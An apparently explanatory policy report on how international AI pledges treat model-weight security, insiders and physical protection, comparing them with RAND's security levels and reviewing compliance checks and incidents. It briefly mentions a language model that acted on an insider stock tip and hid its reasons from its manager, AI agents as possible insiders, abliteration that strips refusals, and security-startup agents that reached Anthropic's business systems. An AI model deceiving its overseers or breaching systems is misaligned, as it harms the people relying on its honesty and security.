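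The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

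The leaders did not mention weights, theft, insiders or physical security. They used "unauthorized access" to mean AI systems breaking into other people's computers, not people breaking into AI companies. The capability thresholds resemble part of a graded standard, but crossing one would lead to a meeting of states rather than stronger protection for the model.

One of the leaders' requests, that companies give evaluators "sufficient access" to assess risks, could make model weights harder to secure. Some evaluations require access to a model's internals, and every outsider with such access becomes a possible insider threat. The leaders did not address how companies should manage this risk.

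### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Sources disagree about who signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also counted six states and ten companies. The newest official list is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November. It has nine states and nine companies:

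- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies that had also signed the Seoul Commitments:** Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **Other companies:** Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK are additions to the Canadian list, which was still "being updated" when Canada published it. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and the Dutch government does not explain why. Stanciuc reported that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

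The signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation, but they left out the security clause that each contains. The word "weight" occurs only in "open-weight", and employees appear only as possible whistleblowers, for whom governments promise confidential channels. The text does not mention theft, insider threats or physical security.

Several of the promises nevertheless depend on weight security. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", but these would not reach a stolen copy. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. They discuss this danger alongside the benefits of open-weight models, but a thief could also remove the safeguards from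 a stolen copy of a closed model.

The passage on incidents comes closest to covering theft. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, among companies as well as governments. Such incidents would presumably include a theft of weights. But sharing information would help only after the theft, and recognising the value of sharing is weaker than promising to share.

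The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". They want the framework to focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and on loss of control. They have not said whether the standards will cover how developers store and guard weights. According to Stanciuc, the French group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak.

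The Paris Call's strongest wording is a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If a national authority adopted a weight security standard and treated it as a safety standard, developers that signed the Call would already have promised to follow it.

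## What must a signatory do about insiders and physical access?

A company that endorses the Hiroshima Code accepts duties about both insiders and physical security, while the Seoul Commitments include an explicit promise only about insiders. Few kinds of conduct would clearly breach either text, because neither defines an insider, limits how many people may have access to the weights, or lists the sites to protect. A developer that did nothing would be in breach, but one that took a few poorly executed measures could usually claim to comply.

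The security lists that RAND published in 2024 show how specific such promises could have been. Each level adds to the ones below it. The main measures on people and buildings are:

| Level | Access to the weights | Staff and other people | Buildings and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A log of which accounts accessed the weights, and when | Basic security training for new employees | Weights mostly in cloud providers' guarded data centres |
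| SL2 | Weights only on servers; monitoring of all copies | Regular compulsory training | Guarded data centres; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access; copy-resistant software; approval by more than one person | An insider threat programme; a way for staff to report risks; tests that simulate insiders | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
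| SL4 | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data | A stronger insider programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | More guards; a detailed log of all access; no devices near the hardware that stores weights |
| SL5 | Storage on an isolated network | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Supervised entry for everyone; rigorous device inspections |

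### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists define "insider" in very different ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that the UK's national authority for personnel security changed its definition in 2023. Until then, an insider was someone who exploited their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to. Now it is anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. A company might have had no insiders under the old definition, but the new one includes every employee, contractor and former employee. The authority calls the few who are dangerous "insider threats".

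The definition of "insider" determines whom a company has to monitor. Under what the G7 governments and the companies at Seoul wrote, a developer could monitor its permanent staff, ignore its contractors, and still describe the result as an insider threat programme.

Outside suppliers are a serious omission. RAND counts vendors with access to information, such as specialists who help a company configure its servers, as a separate route to the weights. In 2022 attackers broke into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through a vendor with access to its systems. The breach gave them access to 366 companies. At SL3, RAND expects a developer's supply chain to be as secure as the developer itself.

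A cloud host's staff work for another company, but some of them can touch the machines that hold the weights. A Seoul signatory could spend its whole insider budget on its own employees and still keep its promise to invest. The Hiroshima Code goes further because the G7 asks for "limited access" to the environment where the weights are, and that limit applies to anyone who can enter, whoever employs them.

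The term "insider" also applies to software. An AI agent that runs training jobs may have the same access to the weights as the engineer who started it. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". One of their examples is a language model that acted on an inside tip about a stock, despite having information that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reasons from its manager. They doubt that the model intended to deceive in the way a person would, but the harm to an employer could be much the same.

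It is less clear whether the promises on insider threats cover AI agents. The people who drafted them in 2023 and 2024 probably had employees in mind. Some of RAND's measures, such as access logs and software that makes copying difficult, would work against an agent without any change, but training and personal vetting would not. As of early 2025, Martin and Mercer found that most specialists in personnel security were not thinking about AI insiders and most AI experts were not thinking about insider risk.

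### What a detection programme must contain

Under the Code, an organisation should establish a "robust insider threat detection program". Having no programme would be a breach, but a company could claim to have one if a single employee read the access logs once a month. "Robust" implies something better, though the G7 gave no test for it.

RAND's lists suggest what a serious programme would include. The developer logs every sensitive interaction with the weights, people review the logs, and software flags unusual behaviour. Staff have a way to report concerns. Outside testers try to steal the weights using the access an insider would have, and at SL4 the developer occasionally tests the integrity of its employees.

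Unless the hardware limits outgoing data, a thief can copy the weights within hours, so a team that reviews its alerts each morning could easily miss the theft. A detection programme may therefore be of little use without limits on copying, which the G7 did not ask for.

Some insiders would also be hard to detect by watching for disloyalty. RAND explains that a foreign agency recruiting an employee can invent an identity and a purpose to suit that person's beliefs. It might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. Another employee might accept payment for trying out a new product. An adversary can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose the employee for doing it.

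States sometimes train people before they apply for a job, so monitoring that begins on the first day of work comes too late. A company would need to screen candidates. Neither text mentions screening, although the UK government recommended it in the same month that the G7 issued the Code. Martin and Mercer caution that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence.

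RAND attributes a large share of insider risk to mistakes and careless habits. Action 5 of the Code partly covers this by asking organisations to train staff in their duties and in the organisation's risk management practices. The nearest promise in the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, is to assign responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to carrying out the numbered commitments. A company that could not name anyone responsible for protecting its weights would struggle to claim it was keeping that promise.

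### How limited "limited access" is

Because the G7 put no number on "limited access", only a company that left the weights open to everyone would clearly be in breach.

The phrase also leaves the kind of access undefined. Someone who can read the weights can copy them, but someone who works with them through copy-resistant software cannot easily do so. RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require flexible access to the whole file. A developer with 2,000 people using copy-resistant software and ten able to copy the file is probably safer than one with 100 people able to copy it, even though far more people have "access" at the first developer.

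RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to copy the weights, so a fixed number in the Code would have been controversial. Without setting a number, the G7 could still have asked developers to keep a list of everyone able to copy the weights and to justify each name.

Limiting the number of people with access also does little good if there are copies elsewhere. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy, however well the developer guards the main one. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Some extra copies are unavoidable, since a separate RAND list of controls recommends regular backups in secure locations. Each backup also needs guarding, and the Code does not limit how many a developer may keep.

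### Which sites physical security covers

The Code's duty to provide a secure environment applies to "storing and working with" model weights, so it covers any site where a developer does either, such as its own data centre, a rented one, a backup store, or an office where engineers have the weights on their machines. The G7 made no exception for rented or foreign buildings.

RAND also considers models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. The Code's wording is broad enough to cover these, but it only obliges the developer to have "measures to require" a secure environment. A clause in the customer's contract might be enough, even if the developer never visited the building.

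Data centres abroad raise a harder problem because guards cannot stop the government of the country they work in. RAND lists a military takeover of the site among the ways to steal weights. It also warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. If the host government obtained the weights through a legal order, the developer could argue that the access was not "unauthorized". The G7 did not address this or ask developers to consider the host country when they choose a site.

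The Code also leaves open how well each site must be protected. The G7 asked for "appropriate" access controls and let each organisation decide what is appropriate, so a locked door and a badge reader might comply, although leaving servers in an unlocked room would not. RAND's measures are much easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether a data centre has guards at night, when staff last searched it for hidden devices, and whether anyone has tested its defences by trying to break in.

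The Seoul Commitments do not mention physical security. If a burglar with no connection to a developer broke into its data centre and stole a server, the promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" would not clearly apply, because the burglar is not an insider and may not have hacked anything. The "robust security controls" in paragraph III could include guards and locks, but the paragraph lists them only as an example of a safeguard that a company might choose.

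A company's own risk thresholds could still make physical security necessary, because a signatory that fears theft cannot honestly call the remaining risk acceptable if its building is easy to enter. But this applies only if the company considered burglary when it assessed the risk.

### Two developers compared

Two imaginary developers have equally dangerous models. At Developer A, 500 staff can read the weights, and the only physical protection is the office badge system. At Developer B, 15 staff can read them, each access requires approval from two people, and the weights are kept in a guarded facility.

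| Requirement | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima: limited access to weights | Can claim it, if A has more than 500 staff | Can claim it |
| Hiroshima: appropriately secure environment | Can claim it, if A judges the risk to be low | Can claim it |
| Hiroshima: robust physical security | Doubtful, but "robust" has no definition | Can claim it |
| Hiroshima: insider threat detection programme | Arguable | Arguable |
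| Seoul: investment in insider threat safeguards | Can claim it after almost any spending | Can claim it |
| Seoul: safeguards that keep risk within thresholds | Depends on A's thresholds | Depends on B's thresholds |
| RAND: SL3 | Falls short | Has some of the measures |

In the row on detection, neither developer, as described, has a way to detect an insider. B's controls prevent theft, but a strict reader could say that B falls short of the Code because it has not established a detection programme. If A then bought a basic log-monitoring tool, A would comply on this point and B would not, although B's weights would still be far safer. Both developers can reply by pointing to their access lists, of 500 people at A and 15 at B, because the G7 gave limiting access to weights as an example of how to establish such a programme.

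Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person is willing is then about 39% at Developer A and 1.5% at Developer B. If two-person approval means that a thief at Developer B needs a willing colleague, the chance that at least two of the 15 people there are willing is about 1 in 10,000.

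The real figures are unknown, and assuming independence favors B, since an agency that recruits one employee may recruit another. An honest colleague might also approve a request without checking it. Even so, the gap between the two developers is very large, and a reader couldn't reliably detect it from either text.

RAND's scale does distinguish the two developers. Developer A falls short of even SL2, which calls for guarded data centres. Developer B has several of the SL3 measures, including approval by more than one person. To reach SL3, it would still need software that prevents the 15 people who can read the weights from copying them, regular sweeps for hidden devices, and a second independent layer of security.

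### Why a trade-secret standard can fall short

The G7's request to protect weights to the same standard as trade secrets is a substantial requirement for a company that already guards its secrets carefully. But a business normally weighs the cost of security against its own potential losses, and leaves out the harm a theft could do to others.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft is 2% a year, and that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion, for instance through cyberattacks that use the stolen model.

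| | Developer's loss only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one theft | $2 billion | $22 billion |
| Yearly chance of theft | 2% | 2% |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $440 million |

Each year, it makes sense to spend at most the expected yearly loss on eliminating the risk. That limit is $40 million for a developer that considers only its own losses and $440 million for one that considers everyone's.

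In practice, security reduces the risk of theft but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a set of measures costs $100 million a year and lowers the chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. The developer's own expected losses fall by $30 million a year, so it doesn't buy them. Expected losses to everyone, including the developer, would fall by $330 million, more than three times the cost. The developer still meets the G7's benchmark, because it treats its weights as it treats its other secrets.

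The gap could be smaller than this, because lawsuits, fines and lost customers would shift some of the public's losses back onto the developer. Nobody knows how large the public's losses would be, and they will vary greatly between models. For a model that is profitable but harmless, a trade-secret standard could even lead to more protection than the public needs. The benchmark fails mainly for the models that most need protection, which are those that could do great harm to outsiders.

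### The OpenAI arrest

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 is a useful test of the pledges' wording because the alleged conduct involved both an insider and a building. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no court has heard the case yet.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The engineer had no authority to enter the room, where meetings often covered confidential research, product plans and the company's technical progress.

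ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI alleges that this camera filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

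He faces one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. His lawyer said in a bail request that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer had wrongly assumed the investigation was over (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审*). A judge granted bail of $1 million in November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

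If the allegations are true, the Seoul promise on insiders would not cover the incident, because that promise concerns only safeguards for weights. The recorder could capture speech, and nobody has suggested that weights were in the room. A limit on access to weights under either text would not have prevented the recording.

The Hiroshima Code is broader. The heading of Action 6 includes both physical security and insider threats, and the text below it lists "algorithms" among the assets that an organisation might protect. Conversations about unpublished research could reveal those algorithms, so the Code probably does apply to the conference room. But the sentence that lists algorithms begins "These may include", which makes it a weak basis for criticising anyone.

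It would also be hard to show that OpenAI had breached the Code. Staff found the recorder within about two days, and the company traced it to a suspect and called the FBI. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its detection programme worked. A critic could answer that a room used for such sensitive meetings should have had better protection from the start, and that an employee could apparently enter it without permission. Both positions are defensible because the G7 never defined "robust".

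RAND's measures would have helped only in part. Its routine sweeps for unauthorised devices begin at SL3 but cover only premises that hold weights. A ban on unauthorised devices that also covers a company's other sensitive assets appears only at SL4. A developer could therefore follow RAND's SL3 list and still never search its meeting rooms. This could also put the weights at risk, because a recording of executives might reveal where the weights are, who can access them and how they are defended.

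### The case for loose wording

A promise can be precise about results without revealing methods. A developer could promise that its weights would withstand a criminal gang, or that fewer than 50 people can copy them, without naming those people or describing the alarms. Secrecy is still one reasonable argument for writing the promises as the governments and companies did, and RAND accepts that companies have information about their security that they cannot responsibly share. But RAND published its own lists in full, which suggests that a good deal of detail is safe to discuss in public.

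Changing technology is another argument for keeping the promises general, but it justifies only some of the gaps on insiders and buildings. A code that required specific tools in 2023 might have aged badly. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections, and in mid-2024 it described confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running, as promising but not ready for production. Guards, visitor logs, searches and two-person approval are also missing from the promises, and these old methods will not soon be obsolete. The Seoul signatories could have made firmer promises and revised them later, because their text already allows a company's approach to evolve with the science as long as the company publishes its reasons.

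Expert disagreement is a good reason to leave SL4 and SL5 out of an international text, but not to leave out the basics. RAND's experts were most divided about those two levels, so precise wording might have fixed the wrong answer in place. Even at SL3, where RAND's insider measures begin, most of their differences were about details, apart from the number of people with access. The G7 could have asked for guarded data centres and a log of every access to the weights without taking a side in these disputes.

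The strongest argument for vague terms is that more companies will sign them. The Seoul Commitments drew companies from an unusually wide range of countries, and stricter terms would probably have deterred some of them. Even a vague promise gives journalists, customers and governments something to quote back to a company, and negotiators can tighten it later. But if Developers A and B can both make the same promise, the public cannot use it to tell them apart, and A may appear safer than it is. Which consideration matters more depends on whether companies that sign a vague text go on to improve their security.

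Governments could have eased the trade-off between a strict text and a widely signed one by asking every company to sign the same text and state which attackers its defences should withstand. A small developer might have named opportunistic hackers, while a leading one might have named criminal gangs and its own insiders. Both could have signed, and readers would have known that their promises differed.

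## How is compliance checked, and what have the checks found?

Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments provides for an inspector, so anyone checking compliance has to rely on companies' own reports, mainly their answers to an OECD questionnaire, and on what outside researchers find in company documents. These checks have found that most companies publish little about how they protect model weights, but have not established how hard any company's weights would be to steal.

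### How the HAIP Reporting Framework works

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework is a questionnaire about the Hiroshima Code. Organisations that choose to take part describe their own practices. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers but does not certify that anyone follows the Code. On the original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, submitters confirm that their answers are accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge, but they do not have to attach evidence.

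According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, the G7 committed in March 2024 to finding ways to monitor use of the Code. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and in February 2025 launched a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections and no page limit. It published the first 19 reports in May 2025, and the total had reached 24 by late November. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American.

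Many of the 24 reporting organisations probably have no frontier model to protect. They include telecoms operators, consultancies and data service providers, and three have fewer than ten employees. Some leading developers cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This requirement probably rules out the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments. Even among the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire, fewer than half submitted a report.

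### What version 1 asked about weights

The security questions are in section 2, under question g. The OECD first asks how an organisation implements security practices "pertaining to operational and cyber/physical security", and then divides the question into five parts:

- **Part i** is about how the organisation assesses cybersecurity risks and what policies it has to improve the security of advanced AI systems.
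- **Part ii** is about how it protects its most valuable secrets, "for example by limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights". It also covers what keeps weights, algorithms, servers and datasets in "an appropriately secure environment, with limited access controls in place".
- **Part iii** is about how it manages vulnerabilities, including with others.
- **Part iv** reads: "How often are security measures reviewed?"
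- **Part v** reads: "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?"

Nearly all of this comes from Action 6 of the Code, but Action 6 oddly lists limiting access to weights as an example of detecting insider threats. The OECD corrected this in the questionnaire, which lists limiting access as an example of protecting secrets and has a separate question on detection. A company that gives few people access to its weights but has no detection programme therefore has to report those two facts separately.

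Only part iv calls for a specific figure. Part v can be answered with a yes or a no, so a company with a token programme could answer "yes" as truthfully as one with a dedicated team. None of the parts covers how many people can copy the weights, how many copies exist, or which attackers the defences should stop.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the simpler and more structured form was meant to attract more participants, especially smaller companies. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* still covers weights, insiders and physical security, but mostly through tick-box questions.

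| Topic | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Open question | Box for limiting access to proprietary AI assets by role or need-to-know | Now a tick box |
| Storage of weights | Open question | Boxes for access-controlled storage, specialised security hardware and access logs | Now tick boxes, but more specific |
| Physical security | Mentioned in the opening question | Box for restricting physical access to servers, GPUs or devices that host AI | Now a tick box, but more explicit |
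| Insider threats | Yes-or-no question about a detection programme | Boxes for screening, monitoring, training and response procedures | Direct question cut; more measures covered |
| Security reviews | Question about how often they happen | Box for regular review | Frequency dropped |
| Vulnerability management | Open question | Same question, with boxes | Now tick boxes |
| Description in the organisation's own words | Possible in every part | One question on the main security measures | Reduced |

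The new insider section is better in that it covers the screening of job candidates, which neither the Code nor the Seoul Commitments mentions. But organisations no longer have to state whether they have a detection programme. The closest box is for monitoring "unauthorized internal access or suspicious activity", and no box lets a company report that it has no programme. If a company leaves the monitoring box blank, a reader cannot tell whether it does no monitoring or chose to describe its approach in the "Other" field, as the OECD allows.

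Tick boxes make it easier to compare companies. A researcher could count how many developers screen staff or log access to their weights, which is difficult with essays of different lengths. But a ticked box shows only that a measure exists. The two imaginary developers from the previous section, A with 500 staff able to read the weights and B with 15, could both tick the box for limiting access by role. Both could also tick the box for restricting physical access, A because its office has a badge system and B because its facility has guards.

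In several places, organisations can also tick a box to report that they have delegated responsibility by contract to "model or infrastructure providers". This makes sense for a company that uses another developer's model and holds no weights. But if a developer that rents its data centre ticks the box, readers don't learn what the data centre's owner has agreed to do.

Most of the useful detail must therefore come from question 11.E, where organisations describe their main security measures and indicate which are specific to particularly sensitive assets. The OECD does not ask there for a security level or a type of attacker. In another optional prompt, organisations may explain how their safeguards are "graduated by capability or propensity level". Developers could describe a graded approach to weight security there, or skip the prompt if they have none.

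More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, had pledged to report under version 2.0 by its launch. Anthropic was not among them, but could still submit a report without a pledge. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next review to submit reports by 1 September 2026.

### What reviewers found in the first reports

The OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 submissions in September 2025. Bogen and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of reported practices, so it could show what organisations claimed to do but not whether they did it. Companies also told the OECD that they had been unsure how to answer. Some did not know whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems, or whether to write as a developer or a user of AI.

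The study by Bogen and colleagues is more critical. They read all 24 reports (9 to 60 pages each), received 110 responses to a survey, and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. They found that most answers, even relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations rarely gave figures to support their claims, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

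That last problem matters a great deal for weight security. If a company writes that it restricts access to weights through special hardware, but the hardware is still on order, the weights don't yet have that protection.

Developers of large general-purpose models, who hold the most valuable weights, did not always give the fullest answers. Some wrote at length about governance but relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave short answers with links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may disclose less detail than they could and manage their image through their own documents instead. Links are also a problem because a company can change the linked page after submitting its report.

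The problem came partly from the questions. When the OECD asked whether an organisation did something, the organisation often confirmed that it did without giving details. Bogen and colleagues give privacy as an example, but the question on insider threat detection has the same form.

Comparison was also difficult because the organisations' answers differed in scope. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on specific models. A company-wide answer is of limited use for judging graded security, because a developer may guard its newest model far more closely than an older one, and the answer may not show which protections apply to which weights.

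The study recommends mixing structured and open questions, which the OECD adopted in version 2.0. It also recommends that organisations disclose whether an independent auditor has checked any part of their report and, if so, who checked it, when, and what they found. The security questions in version 2.0 do not ask for this. An audit would be especially useful for weight security because an auditor can inspect measures that a company has good reason to keep secret, then publish only the conclusion.

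Companies may resist changes that would make them easier to rank. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to their proposal for scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues point out that better comparisons could expose a company's gaps relative to its competitors. A company with unusually good security has reason to want such comparisons, since it has little chance to prove its advantage in the current reports.

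### How Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies

Wang and colleagues have nevertheless scored 16 companies on an earlier set of commitments, which 15 of them made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. The results are relevant to the Hiroshima Code because its clause on insiders and weights comes largely from the text of those commitments.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. A company scored 1 if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. They counted evidence published up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two researchers scored independently. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

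Three indicators concerned weight security: cybersecurity practices for weights, an insider threat detection programme, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Only five companies scored on any of them.

| Company | Evidence of cybersecurity for weights | Evidence of insider threat detection | Evidence of limited staff access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
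| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0% |

Weight security averaged 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments, compared with 52% across all 30 indicators. The next lowest, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaged 34%.

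All 16 companies had promised to set up an insider threat detection programme, but only Anthropic had published evidence of one, as part of its security standard. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points by describing secure research environments and access control systems. Insider threat detection was one of the five indicators OpenAI missed, although it had the highest overall score, at 83%.

### What a score of zero means

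A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept that part of its promise, not that the company failed to protect its weights. The companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, except under one commitment on public reporting, and the researchers accept that some may have stayed silent for security reasons.

OpenAI's zero on insider detection illustrates the point. The researchers' reference list includes a 2024 news article with the headline *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*. Press reports did not count towards the scores, so OpenAI could have been building a programme and still received a zero. (Advertising a job is also weak evidence that a programme works.)

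The scoring rules also made weight security look somewhat worse relative to other commitments. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received points for watermarking, which helped raise the average watermarking score to 92%. Companies that largely do not develop models received no similar credit for weight security, although they had few or no weights to protect. A promise about unreleased weights also means less for Meta, which was publishing the weights of its main models.

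These problems do not explain the whole gap. Only companies among the first seven signatories, which joined in July 2023, earned any points for weight security, and nearly all of those seven were leading developers. Together, the seven earned 8 of 21 possible points, or 38%, compared with an average of 69% across all the commitments. So even the companies the promise most clearly applied to had published much less about weights than about other subjects.

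Secrecy is also only a partial explanation. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that others could disclose more without weakening their defences. The inference is reasonable for such basic facts. A thief would gain very little from learning that a company has an insider threat programme, and would probably assume it has one anyway.

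A score of 1 calls for as much caution as a 0, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard, even if the same company's other conduct was inconsistent with those steps. The three companies with 67% therefore disclosed more than the rest but may not have had better security. A company that published nothing and kept its weights on an isolated network would have scored below all three.

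Wang and colleagues recommend that promises state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it, with the details in an appendix if necessary. They also recommend that promises suit the company's role and be verifiable by the public, for instance through a report six months after signing on what the company did about each promise.

Some companies had already published accounts of their own progress, but these could be vague. One company wrote, "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models". Wang and colleagues preferred a web page where Anthropic lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments, but they noted that such a page does not prove the actions were sufficient.

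### What companies have disclosed since 2024

That study's evidence ends a few weeks before the OECD launched its questionnaire. Companies now have a standard place, their Hiroshima Code reports, to answer the questions that Wang and colleagues had to research themselves. More companies have also published frontier safety frameworks, some with security levels for weights, which the next section examines. A new count using the same 30 indicators would probably give higher scores for weight security, although part of the rise would come from better disclosure rather than better security.

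A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), suggests that the central problem remains. The institute, an American nonprofit, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers from the US, China and Europe, five of which also answered a survey. It used 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts awarded the grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

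None of the 37 indicators measures weight protection. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, meaning whether a model could help a hacker. Anthropic's B- and Mistral's F on safety frameworks do not show that Anthropic's weights are harder to steal, because the grades are for written policies and Mistral had not published one.

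Mistral did break a promise. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Sixteen months later, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral or from Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. This is the clearest finding of non-compliance from any of these checks, and it was possible only because the promise specified a public document and a deadline, neither of which is part of the promise to invest in protecting weights.

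The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. This affects weight security indirectly. In Seoul, companies pledged not to develop a model whose risks exceed their thresholds, but that pledge enforces good security only if a company is willing to stop.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

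Security incidents might offer better evidence, because a company does not choose when they happen. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had gained limited access.

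AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the exposed material included meeting notes, Slack messages, and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said nobody had reached its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

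The incident is direct evidence about the security of Anthropic's business systems, but much weaker evidence about the security of its weights. An outside group got into several of the business systems quickly through a supplier's software, a route RAND had warned about. A careful developer keeps its weights on separate systems with stricter controls, so an intruder who can read the sales team's notes may be no closer to them. The fact that the weights were untouched proves they were well protected only if the agents tried to reach them and failed. Anthropic's statement is also self-reported.

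A breach of the human resources system could put the weights at risk indirectly, even if the intruder never came near them. Pay records and private messages could help a hostile agency work out which employees handle the weights, and which of them are short of money or unhappy at work. That could make an insider attack easier months later.

None of this clearly breaches the pledges. The Seoul promise covers safeguards for weights, and Anthropic said its weights were not accessed. The Hiroshima Code is broader, but Anthropic could point out that its monitoring worked at least in part. The intrusion would not have lowered Anthropic's weight security score from Wang and colleagues, because they counted only companies' own documents.

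An earlier case also involved a supplier. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release, when the model was limited to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Using a hosted model without permission differs from stealing its weights, because the developer can still cut off access.

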